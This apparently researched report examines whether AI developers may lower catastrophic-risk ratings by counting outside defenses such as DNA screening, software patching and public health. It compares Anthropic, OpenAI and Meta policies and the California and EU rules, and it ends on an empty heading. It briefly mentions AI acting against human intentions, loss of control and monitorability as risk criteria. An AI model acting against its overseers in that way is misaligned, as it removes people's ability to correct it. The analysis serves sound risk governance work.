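# Whether AI developers may count society's defenses when rating a model's catastrophic risk

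## How a model's catastrophic risk is rated and where outside defenses enter

Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable AI models, publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have since written their own. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes these policies as concentrating on a few extreme harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against human intentions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

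Most of these catastrophes need more than a capable model. Someone also has to attempt the attack, obtain what it requires and carry it out. At several of these steps, the attacker meets outside defenses, which are protections that the AI developer neither runs nor controls. For example, a company that makes DNA to order may refuse a suspicious order, or a software maker may already have fixed the flaw that an intruder hopes to use. "Safeguards" here means only what the developer runs itself, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters (classifiers) that catch dangerous exchanges, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

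Developers and their critics disagree about whether a developer may lower its own model's risk rating to account for outside defenses. Such a reduction is called credit, and a rating without it is called a stand-alone rating.

### The order of a rating

Company policies use different terms, but the steps in a rating are usually the same. The company describes a threat scenario, tests the model's capabilities without safeguards, compares the results with a threshold, chooses safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides on release.

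The threat scenario describes an attacker and a route to disaster. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, works back to the pathways that could lead there, and asks which abilities a model would need to help. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills gain enough scientific ability to complete complex chemical or biological work.

Testers then measure the model with its safeguards off to find out the most that an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and equips it with the best software tools available. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Its biological tests follow five stages of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They measure how much help the model could give at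 each stage, but not whether a supplier would actually fill an order.

The next step is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" covers abilities that make an unprecedented kind of attack possible. Meta sorts models into moderate or lower, high, and critical. In cybersecurity, a Meta model stays in the lowest band if it scores under 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. Doubt can count against a model at this step. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A company rates each field separately, so one model can have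 several ratings. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* and its linked coverage.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer looks for safeguards and may still release it. For each way the harm could occur, OpenAI lists the relevant safeguards, the evidence that they work and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after counting them. Meta repeats its threat modeling with the safeguards in place and requires the risk to fall to the moderate band or lower. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. A single model can go through this process more than once. OpenAI said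 in November 2026, as EconoTimes reported, that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

These details may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

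### Three outside defenses and where each acts

In DNA synthesis screening, companies that sell custom-made DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Screening acts at the acquisition stage of a biological attack, before the attacker has the material.

Software patching defends against a different kind of attack. A vendor's patch repairs a flaw that attackers could use to enter a system, and it protects only the systems on which someone has installed it. Patching does not at first protect against a zero-day, which is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about.

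Public health preparedness covers disease surveillance, protective equipment, vaccines, treatments and the staff to use them. It takes effect after a pathogen is released. Good preparedness may end an outbreak before it becomes a catastrophe, or it may only make the catastrophe smaller, and an analyst has to decide which effect a given estimate describes.

Developers can support outside defenses without controlling them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) puts this support in a separate category, "supporting ecosystem mitigations", whose examples include better DNA synthesis screening, wastewater monitoring and tools for finding flaws in critical infrastructure. The Forum concedes that developers will often not be the main actors in society's defenses.

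### Risk as a product

None of the company procedures above needs a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object to this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that the companies set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a source of risk, and don't measure the risk itself. Their alternative, developed at the research group SaferAI, multiplies how often someone starts the chain of events leading to harm, the probability that the whole chain is then completed, and the amount of harm if it is.

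For a biological attack, a simple version with one factor for each obstacle looks like this:

yearly risk = attempts per year × success in production × materials obtained × release not stopped

Multiplying the result by the harm from one catastrophe gives the expected harm per year. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Factor (invented figures) | With screening | Without screening |
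|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Success in production | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Materials obtained | 0.5 | 1 |
| Release not stopped | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yearly risk | 0.8% | 1.6% |

An attempt rate of 0.1 means one serious attempt every ten years. One attacker in five has the skill to produce the agent. Screening turns away half of those who try to get the materials, and public health measures stop one release in five. The product, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, is 0.008, or 0.8% a year. (Strictly, this is the expected number of catastrophes per year, but at such small values it is nearly equal to the probability.) Without screening, the materials factor rises from 0.5 to 1 and the risk doubles to 1.6%. If each catastrophe killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 80 deaths a year with screening and 160 without.

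The 1.6% still includes credit for society's defenses, because the last factor is below 1 on the assumption that public health measures sometimes work. Setting that factor to 1 as well gives 2%, the stand-alone figure for this example.

The AI model mainly affects the first two factors in the chain, since it may lead more people to try and help more of them succeed. Refusals and access limits reduce both effects. A safeguard that cut the chance of success in production from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the risk, exactly as the hypothetical screening does, and the calculation is the same whoever runs the protection. Any reason to treat outside defenses differently has to rest on something other than the arithmetic, such as doubts about whether the developer can know that they work or rely on them to last.

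For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step and the money lost per successful attack. Patching would lower the probability of getting in. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), follows this rule by having experts estimate an attacker's chance at each step given the step before.

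Real estimates would also be much less precise than 0.8%. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range for every factor, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from those ranges many times and combines them to produce a spread of possible risks. They admit that there is little data on harms traceable to AI to check such a model against. In biology, the rarity of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the estimate.

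### Where credit enters

Developers can give credit for society's defenses before anybody tests the model, when they choose scenarios and word thresholds. OpenAI and Meta both limit their most closely tracked risks to harms that are felt at once or are "irremediable", meaning that no feasible measures could repair them. OpenAI explains its Critical threshold in biology partly by the lack of defenses, because a new agent could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards". If vaccines could one day be made and distributed within weeks, that explanation would weaken, and a company could redraw the threshold even if the model had not changed.

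Outside defenses are built even more firmly into cybersecurity thresholds. One of Meta's scenarios assumes a target with security practices typical for its kind. To reach the high band, a model might, for example, have to break into a realistic corporate network end to end without alerting standard defenses. A model that ordinary defenses catch therefore gets a lower rating than it would on an unprotected network. This may well be the sensible way to run the test, since real targets have defenses, but the rating still gives credit for those defenses, although nobody has recorded it as credit.

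Outside defenses can also enter through the probabilities in the chain. Meta reserves the option of considering barriers to misuse such as restricted materials and lab facilities, which amounts to setting the materials factor below 1. Experts can also give credit for such defenses without noticing. An expert estimating how often a novice would obtain a certain material will probably picture today's suppliers, with whatever screening they do, unless told to assume there is none.

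The most visible form is an explicit deduction at the end. The developer states a rating without the defense, names the defense, and subtracts: 1.6% without screening, less half for screening, leaves 0.8%. The result equals the one from the chain, but an outsider can now see the size of the deduction and argue with it. (An analyst who had already put 0.5 in the chain and then made the deduction would get 0.4%, counting one defense twice.)

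Industry practice seems to fall short of that. The Frontier Model Forum reports that judgments about whether a deployment is acceptable combine capability assessments, the expected effect of safeguards and "societal resilience". Its later report on mitigations makes acceptability depend partly on "the broader risk landscape". Both phrases leave room for developers to credit outside defenses in the final judgment, but neither comes with a method for working out how much credit to give. Some developers have begun to model residual risk numerically, but the inputs the Forum lists for such models cover only the robustness of the safeguards and the number, skill and persistence of likely attackers.

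### Why marginal risk is a separate question

Developers also lower ratings for a reason that sounds similar, which is that they count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, rather than absolute risk, the total. The rating then depends on what they count as already existing. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before today's AI models. A separate clause on marginal risk uses other AI models for comparison, and allows OpenAI, under conditions, to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection.

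In the invented chain, suppose that one attacker in twenty could produce the agent without AI, and that the yearly risk is 0.2% with both outside defenses at work. Three developers then release models in turn, and each model raises the probability of producing the agent by 0.05. The yearly risk rises to 0.4%, then 0.6%, then 0.8%. Each developer can call its own contribution small because its model adds only 0.2 percentage points compared with the model before it, but together the three models have quadrupled the risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also gives the opposing argument that a developer that holds to a fixed baseline while its competitors do not may put itself at a disadvantage and may not be able to keep using that baseline.

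A model's risk rating can improve because a competitor has released a dangerous model or because outside defenses have improved. The competitor's release makes the world more dangerous, and the next model looks better only by comparison. An outside defense such as better screening makes people safer because it reduces the number of attacks that succeed, whichever model the attacker used.

A single published figure can combine the effect of outside defenses with a subtraction of existing risk. The third developer in the example could report a risk of 0.2% when its model's stand-alone absolute risk is 2%. Screening and public health account for a factor of 2.5 in that tenfold difference, because they stop some attacks in the example. The remaining factor of 4 doesn't reflect any attacks stopped, since it comes from subtracting what attackers could already do without AI or with the two earlier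 models.

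## What company policies, official codes and laws now say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all let outside defenses influence their risk ratings, but none has a general rule for when a defense may count or by how much. Outside defenses have most of their influence early, when a company decides which catastrophes to cover and how to word its thresholds. When assessing residual risk later, each company writes almost entirely about its own safeguards.

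OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and Meta's framework from April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the policy relies less on fixed lists of controls than the other two do. Since rewriting it in February, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the threats the company considered, the protections it had in place and whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

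The table sorts the relevant clauses by the step at which they take effect.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing catastrophes | Criteria appear in each Risk Report | Harms felt at once or beyond repair; nuclear weapons under research only | Same test; nuclear weapons under study only |
| Wording thresholds | Expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons | Hardened targets; few "societal safeguards" against new agents | Typical security practices; common detection tools |
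| Weighing residual risk | Own mitigations, plus any other material factor | Safeguards that "either exist or should be implemented" | Own mitigations |
| Securing model weights | No need to guard against actors under a credible safety regime | No outside condition | No outside condition |

### Which catastrophes the policies cover

OpenAI and Meta share a test that covers a fast harm even if society could later repair it, but a slow harm only if repair is not feasible. Meta adds that "partially remediable" harms may fall outside its framework, in which case it handles them through other safety processes. Both companies cover biological weapons. Since a pandemic takes months to spread, they seem to have judged that vaccines, treatments and other measures would fall short, but neither explains how much better these remedies would have to become to change that judgment.

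At this step a defense gets either full credit or none, whereas in a chain of probabilities it can get partial credit. Under the test that OpenAI and Meta use, a defense good enough to make a slow harm repairable would remove that harm from the policy altogether.

Both companies also keep nuclear weapons out of their main categories, and here they more clearly count society's defenses. Meta reasons that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the materials, and that the expert information a model could provide matters less. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a category for further research in April 2025, citing the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialized equipment, the legal controls on both information and equipment, and the need for classified information to study the subject fully. It still builds and tests safeguards against requests in these areas.

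Governments run many of these barriers. In terms of the invented chain, OpenAI and Meta treat the materials factor as so close to zero that a model's help with the other steps hardly changes the product of all the factors. This reasoning is sound as long as the factor stays that low. Neither company says what evidence would change its view, although OpenAI reviews its research categories periodically and Meta says it will keep consulting specialists.

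Anthropic also reasons from bottlenecks, but for biology it reaches the opposite result. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that could replace scarce human expertise, which the company calls the primary barrier to such weapons today. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists to build a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. If expertise is the main obstacle, a model that supplies it removes most of the protection, and controls on materials count for little. The threshold would overstate the danger if materials turned out to be the harder step.

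Anthropic has also used an outside defense to rank one threat below another. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it said robust defenses against biological and chemical weapons are hard to build, but it ranked chemical weapons lower, partly because repeated small attacks would give chances of detection. Police, intelligence agencies and hospitals would presumably do most of the detecting, and Anthropic controls none of them. If investigators had a 30% chance of stopping a campaign after each attack, it would get past five attacks only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). The 30% is invented, but any ranking of this kind depends on some such number. An attacker who releases a contagious pathogen once doesn't face these repeated chances of detection, so the argument doesn't apply to pandemics.

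### What the thresholds assume about defenders

Besides its scenario of a target with typical security practices, Meta also assumes some defenses in its lists of worrying abilities. They include writing malware that reliably evades common detection tools, moving stolen money past anti-money-laundering controls, and running tens of thousands of fake accounts in spite of verification systems. (Meta runs some of the social networks in question, so not all of those verification systems are outside defenses.)

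OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability includes the ability to attack hardened systems, so the rating already takes some of the targets' defenses into account. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet this definition. The company said that Astra, given suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps.

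Companies compare a model with tools from a fixed year, but they set no fixed date for defenses. OpenAI measures a model's help to novice weapon-makers against the tools of 2021. Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world whose best AI models are from 2023. For defenses, OpenAI refers to the "current" balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity, and Meta refers to the defenses typical of a given kind of target. A rival's newer chatbot therefore can't make a model look safer under the biological thresholds, but better network security can make one look safer under the cyber thresholds.

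That difference is reasonable, because better security does prevent attacks. But neither OpenAI nor Meta commits to recording the level of defense it assumed, so if a later model gets a lower cyber rating, readers may be unable to tell whether the model is weaker or the networks are stronger.

Meta comes closest to openly examining the balance between attackers and defenders. When a model reaches Meta's cyber threshold, the company promises to study how much the new ability helps each side, given each side's actual money, skill and motivation. It will also consider giving special access to defenders such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects. Meta does not explain whether a finding that favors defenders would lower the model's rating, shape the terms of release or change nothing.

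### What may lower the remaining risk

Anthropic promises to analyze the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, which it defines as the risk left after its own mitigations. "Absolute" distinguishes this figure from a comparison with competitors' models. It doesn't establish that the figure is a stand-alone rating, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether the starting point assumes that DNA suppliers screen their orders. In the invented chain, 0.8% with screening and public health at work and 2% without either would both be absolute risks.

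Anthropic also commits to describing in its Risk Reports any other considerations "material to our risk analysis", which could include outside defenses. If the company relied heavily on DNA screening, it would have to say so there, although it could redact details from the public version. The commitment requires disclosure but sets no standard for how good the evidence about screening has to be.

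Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry leave more room for counting outside defenses. At its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it asks a developer for a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. Read literally, this would let a developer base part of the argument on outside defenses, since perfect control of materials would also keep the likelihood down. Anthropic adds that the argument will "likely require" either restrictions on the model's behavior or quick detection of misuse, along with precautions against theft. The developer runs all of these measures, but Anthropic calls them only likely requirements, which leaves open whether outside defenses could replace any of them.

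OpenAI's wording has a similar gap. Its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient based on the model's abilities, the risks described in the threat model, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The list doesn't mention outside defenses separately, though they could shape the threat model. But when OpenAI selects safeguards earlier in the process, it looks for ones that "either exist or should be implemented", without specifying who has to run them.

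On a broad reading, DNA screening would qualify. OpenAI would then need a way to measure its efficacy and a minimum level it must reach, as it requires for every safeguard it selects. This would be the nearest thing to a rule for credit in any of the three policies. But OpenAI's examples support a narrow reading. They are refusal training, monitoring, identity checks, bans and similar measures, and the only clear link to outside protection is a plan to expand the channels for alerting law enforcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18, 2026 has the same emphasis, describing the company's approach as a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

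Meta's conditions for release leave less room for counting society's defenses. In its example of sufficient safeguards for biology, the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests on BioTIER, a test of whether a model declines dangerous biological requests. The threshold is 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting around refusals. A model that refused or safely answered only 60% of the plain requests would miss this example standard even if every DNA supplier screened orders perfectly.

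Outside barriers can still affect the model's rating before Meta reaches that point. Meta's clause on restricted materials and laboratory facilities applies to its evaluations and refers to the "ability to overcome" such barriers. The clause can therefore lower a rating, since a scenario may look less likely when the materials are hard to get, but it can also raise the rating of a model that helps an attacker get around the controls.

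### Stricter rules for arguments about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have procedures for considering one outside factor, the risk from other companies' AI models. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others' systems pose anyway, it must compare competitors' abilities and protections with its own and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

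When such an argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, cannot approve the Risk Report without explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body whose oversight powers include approving Anthropic's choice of external reviewers.

OpenAI's policy lets it relax safeguards after a competitor's release only if it rigorously confirms the release and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

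Neither company has an equivalent procedure for outside defenses. If Anthropic went ahead mainly because it believed DNA suppliers would stop an attacker, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the report by themselves. The board and the trust would receive it promptly afterwards.

The policy's history may explain the difference. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The change allowed Anthropic to argue from comparisons with rivals, and the extra approvals guard against abuse of that argument. Anthropic doesn't mention outside defenses in its explanation, but a mistaken belief in a defense could let through as much risk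 as a mistaken comparison with a rival.

The one explicit exception concerns the theft of model weights. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers under such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The exception gives developers credit for an outside condition, since they could spend less on protection if someone else enforced common rules. Anthropic would rather have third parties govern all relevant developers than rely on each company's promises, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a regime is credible.

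This credit reduces the safeguards a developer needs but does not change the rating of the model's abilities. It is also clearly defined, because meeting a specified condition removes a specified attacker from consideration. Anthropic could write a similar clause for DNA screening, with a condition such as near-complete coverage and a list of the attackers screening would stop, but it has not done so.

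Stronger safeguards at other companies can also raise Anthropic's obligations. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it does.

### California's law and the European code

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. The framework has no rule on outside defenses, but the definitions it uses for legal purposes change how much a defense can matter.

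One reason is that the thresholds for harm differ. For these laws, OpenAI counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Suppose that an engineered outbreak would kill 20,000 people if nobody responded and 500 if health agencies responded well. Counting only deaths, the response would bring the outbreak below the Framework's threshold but not below the legal one. An analyst who rated only the chance of crossing the threshold would therefore give the health agencies full credit under the Framework and none under the laws.

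Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Because the plain meaning sets such a high threshold, a good public health response could count even more toward a lower risk rating.

Another reason is that OpenAI estimates the probability of harm as well as its severity for cyberattacks, for loss of control over a model, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Estimating the chance that a biological attack succeeds requires assumptions about suppliers and hospitals, so the estimate includes outside defenses even if nobody mentions them. OpenAI lists external research, data and market analyses among its sources, which could include evidence about screening or patching. When it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable,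 it considers the scale and probability of harm in light of the safeguards already in place.

For each model it considers acceptable, OpenAI also records its justification, including foreseeable conditions that could invalidate it. OpenAI gives no examples of these conditions, but a developer that relied on DNA screening could record that its rating depends on screening continuing to cover most orders.

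In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and left it to other processes. It argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, among the risks the company must assess. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely largely on measures such as monitoring after release.

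### If a defense weakens after release

A developer can promise to keep its own safeguards running, but not that a DNA company will keep screening orders. Anthropic commits either to maintain the mitigations described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. It makes no such commitment for outside defenses, and the events that require it to produce an analysis between regular reports all involve new or more dangerous models. If an outside defense collapsed, Anthropic could therefore wait to address it until the next report, which might be six months away.

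Meta promises to update its published report on a model promptly when a change in circumstances materially alters the earlier assessment. Its examples are a wider release and a major incident involving the model. The loss of an outside defense would fit the general wording, but an update would depend on someone at Meta noticing the loss and connecting it with the rating.

For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will revise its report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. The loss of an outside defense could meet that test too. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed. If a government drops a screening requirement or a health agency loses its staff while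 the model stays the same, OpenAI's regular review could leave in place a rating that is now too low.

None of the three companies commits itself to checking at intervals whether the outside defenses around its models still work.

### Support without credit

All three companies promise what the Frontier Model Forum calls "supporting ecosystem mitigations". Once a model reaches its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. Meta points to AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval, tools it created to help defenders strengthen their systems.

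OpenAI lists work to strengthen society's defenses among the safeguard guidelines for its thresholds, in the same column as security controls and protections against misuse. It commits to contributing to better cyberdefense policies and tools at the High cyber threshold, and to better public policy and pandemic preparedness at the Critical biological threshold. It doesn't say how large the contribution must be or how to judge whether it has worked, so it is hard to see how a model could fail this requirement.

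In biology, OpenAI attaches the commitment only to the Critical threshold, at which it also halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is odd because the High threshold covers novices who create known biological threats, and pandemic preparedness would help against many of those too.

None of the companies says that spending money or effort on an outside defense lowers a model's rating. A developer that pays for better DNA screening therefore gets the same rating as one that pays nothing, unless the better screening changes the threat model for both.

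### Changes that OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change or remove the wording on outside defenses. Much of the document dates to 2023, and OpenAI's models are approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI also called on leading developers to adopt common limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, describes two principles. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability. AI systems could exceed human abilities only up to a limit, which developers would revisit regularly as safety, cyberdefense and people's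 abilities improved.

The second principle would make credit for outside conditions an explicit rule, permitting more capable models as defenses strengthen and people become more capable. In a post the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and with human capabilities, but he did not mention cyberdefense.

According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI proposes measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, and making the ability to monitor a system the first criterion for passing the initial threshold. The outlet's report describes no comparable measure for cyberdefense or human ability, although both would help determine when the limits could rise.

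## The case for counting outside defenses

The main argument for counting outside defenses is that a model's danger depends on who uses it and what stands in their way. In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only when they specify a context. A developer that rates its model without mentioning DNA suppliers or software patches still makes assumptions about them.

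### Why rate more than the model

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse. Their leading example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The attacker asks the model only for an ordinary email about an urgent deadline and never shows it the harmful page or file, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses work better because they check the message where it arrives, whoever wrote it.

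They reasoned similarly about biological weapons. They argued that information on making pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are getting raw materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so to guarantee that a model never helps a bioterrorist, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering work. They concluded that "defenses against misuse must primarily be located outside models".

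The claim that models add little to what is online is harder to defend now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology. But a novice with excellent advice still needs materials and a laboratory, so the obstacles beyond getting information still matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They thought closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, might have a safety advantage because developers can review past queries to find malicious users. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted many of their points but objected to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property, since some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

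A stand-alone rating also assumes a setting, one in which no supplier screens orders and no hospital treats the sick. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think this setting is unrealistic and to require developers to state which setting they assume. But the realistic setting may not be the right one for deciding on a release, because a forecaster wants the most accurate figure, while a regulator may want one that is unlikely to be too low. Realism can also raise a rating. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* warns that a developer can overestimate risk by ignoring "societal friction" and underestimate it by ignoring attackers' incentives.

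Leaving out a defense can also hide the risk a model adds. Suppose that, in the invented chain from the first section, a model mainly helps attackers get orders past DNA screening, raising their chance of obtaining materials from 0.5 to 0.9. The yearly risk rises from 0.8% to 1.44%. An analyst who assumes there is no screening sets the chance at 1 with or without the model, and gets 1.6% in both cases. That estimate is cautious, but it hides an 80% increase in the actual risk. To notice this kind of danger, a developer has to include the defense in its analysis, even if it doesn't use the defense to justify a lower risk rating.

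### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument into a general policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general technologies did. Their closest thing to a proposal about ratings is to stop measuring risk "solely in terms of offensive capabilities" and to look at the offense-defense balance in each field, meaning how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders. A model that finds software flaws might then count as a benefit, because defenders can run it on their own systems and fix the flaws first.

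They want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to limit both the likelihood and severity of harm after a shock such as the theft of a model's weights. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a single leak or a cheaper training method can defeat it.

A developer could not easily put a number on how much outside defenses reduce a model's risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe, arguing that there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. They also note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, no one could justify halving a risk estimate because of DNA screening, although a developer could still say that screening makes an attack harder.

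Their claim that existing defenses against bioterrorism "will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism" needs qualifying too. Screening that stops half of all attackers may keep stopping half after a model comes out, but if the model triples the number of attempts, the yearly risk in the invented chain rises from 0.8% to 2.4%.

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply, points to automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided experts for years, and although anyone could download them, they became standard equipment for defenders. The reply acknowledges that the early internet was less reassuring, because attackers had the upper hand for a time and 15-year-olds could bring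 down leading shopping sites.

They also concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now, and that government policy on resilience has been "underwhelming". They argue that society should build defenses, so a developer that used their argument to lower a cyber rating today would be counting protection that, by their account, many targets lack.

### The marginal-risk framework

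*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed method for estimating how much misuse risk open models add to what closed models or older technology already pose. Open models are those whose weights are widely available. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps. The table shows the paper's own example, the automated search for software flaws.

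| Step | What the analyst does | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the attackers and their resources | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | Describes the risk without open models | Skilled attackers already automate the search and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defenses | Describes what already protects people | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws |
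| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence of what open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models |
| 5. Ease of defense | Considers how defenders could adapt | Language models improve testing tools, and defenders know their own systems |
| 6. Assumptions | States what the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them, and the balance does not shift dramatically |

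They judged the marginal risk low in this case. Following the same steps, they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people can adapt open models to depict a particular person, many of the models run on a phone, and the available defenses are weak. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete.

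At the third step, an analyst gives credit in the sense used here. Spam filters catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that only writes more such emails adds less harm than its skill suggests. At the fifth step, the analyst is also supposed to anticipate defenses that nobody has built yet. That is reasonable in a forecast but could be reckless in a release decision, because the model would be available at once and the defense might never arrive. Kapoor and colleagues call their work "not a complete framework for making release decisions", since it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that no one has thought of.

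The software example also shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions in the last step. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This does not overturn a judgment about the open models of 2024, because it is a company's claim about its own closed model, and defenders can use such models too. But an analyst can no longer assume that the balance between attackers and defenders will stay the same, and would have to work through all six steps again.

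Writers on open models still use the approach. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models and recommends lighter measures for releases well below that level. It also warns that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with a baseline, and that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow.

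### From open models to closed ones

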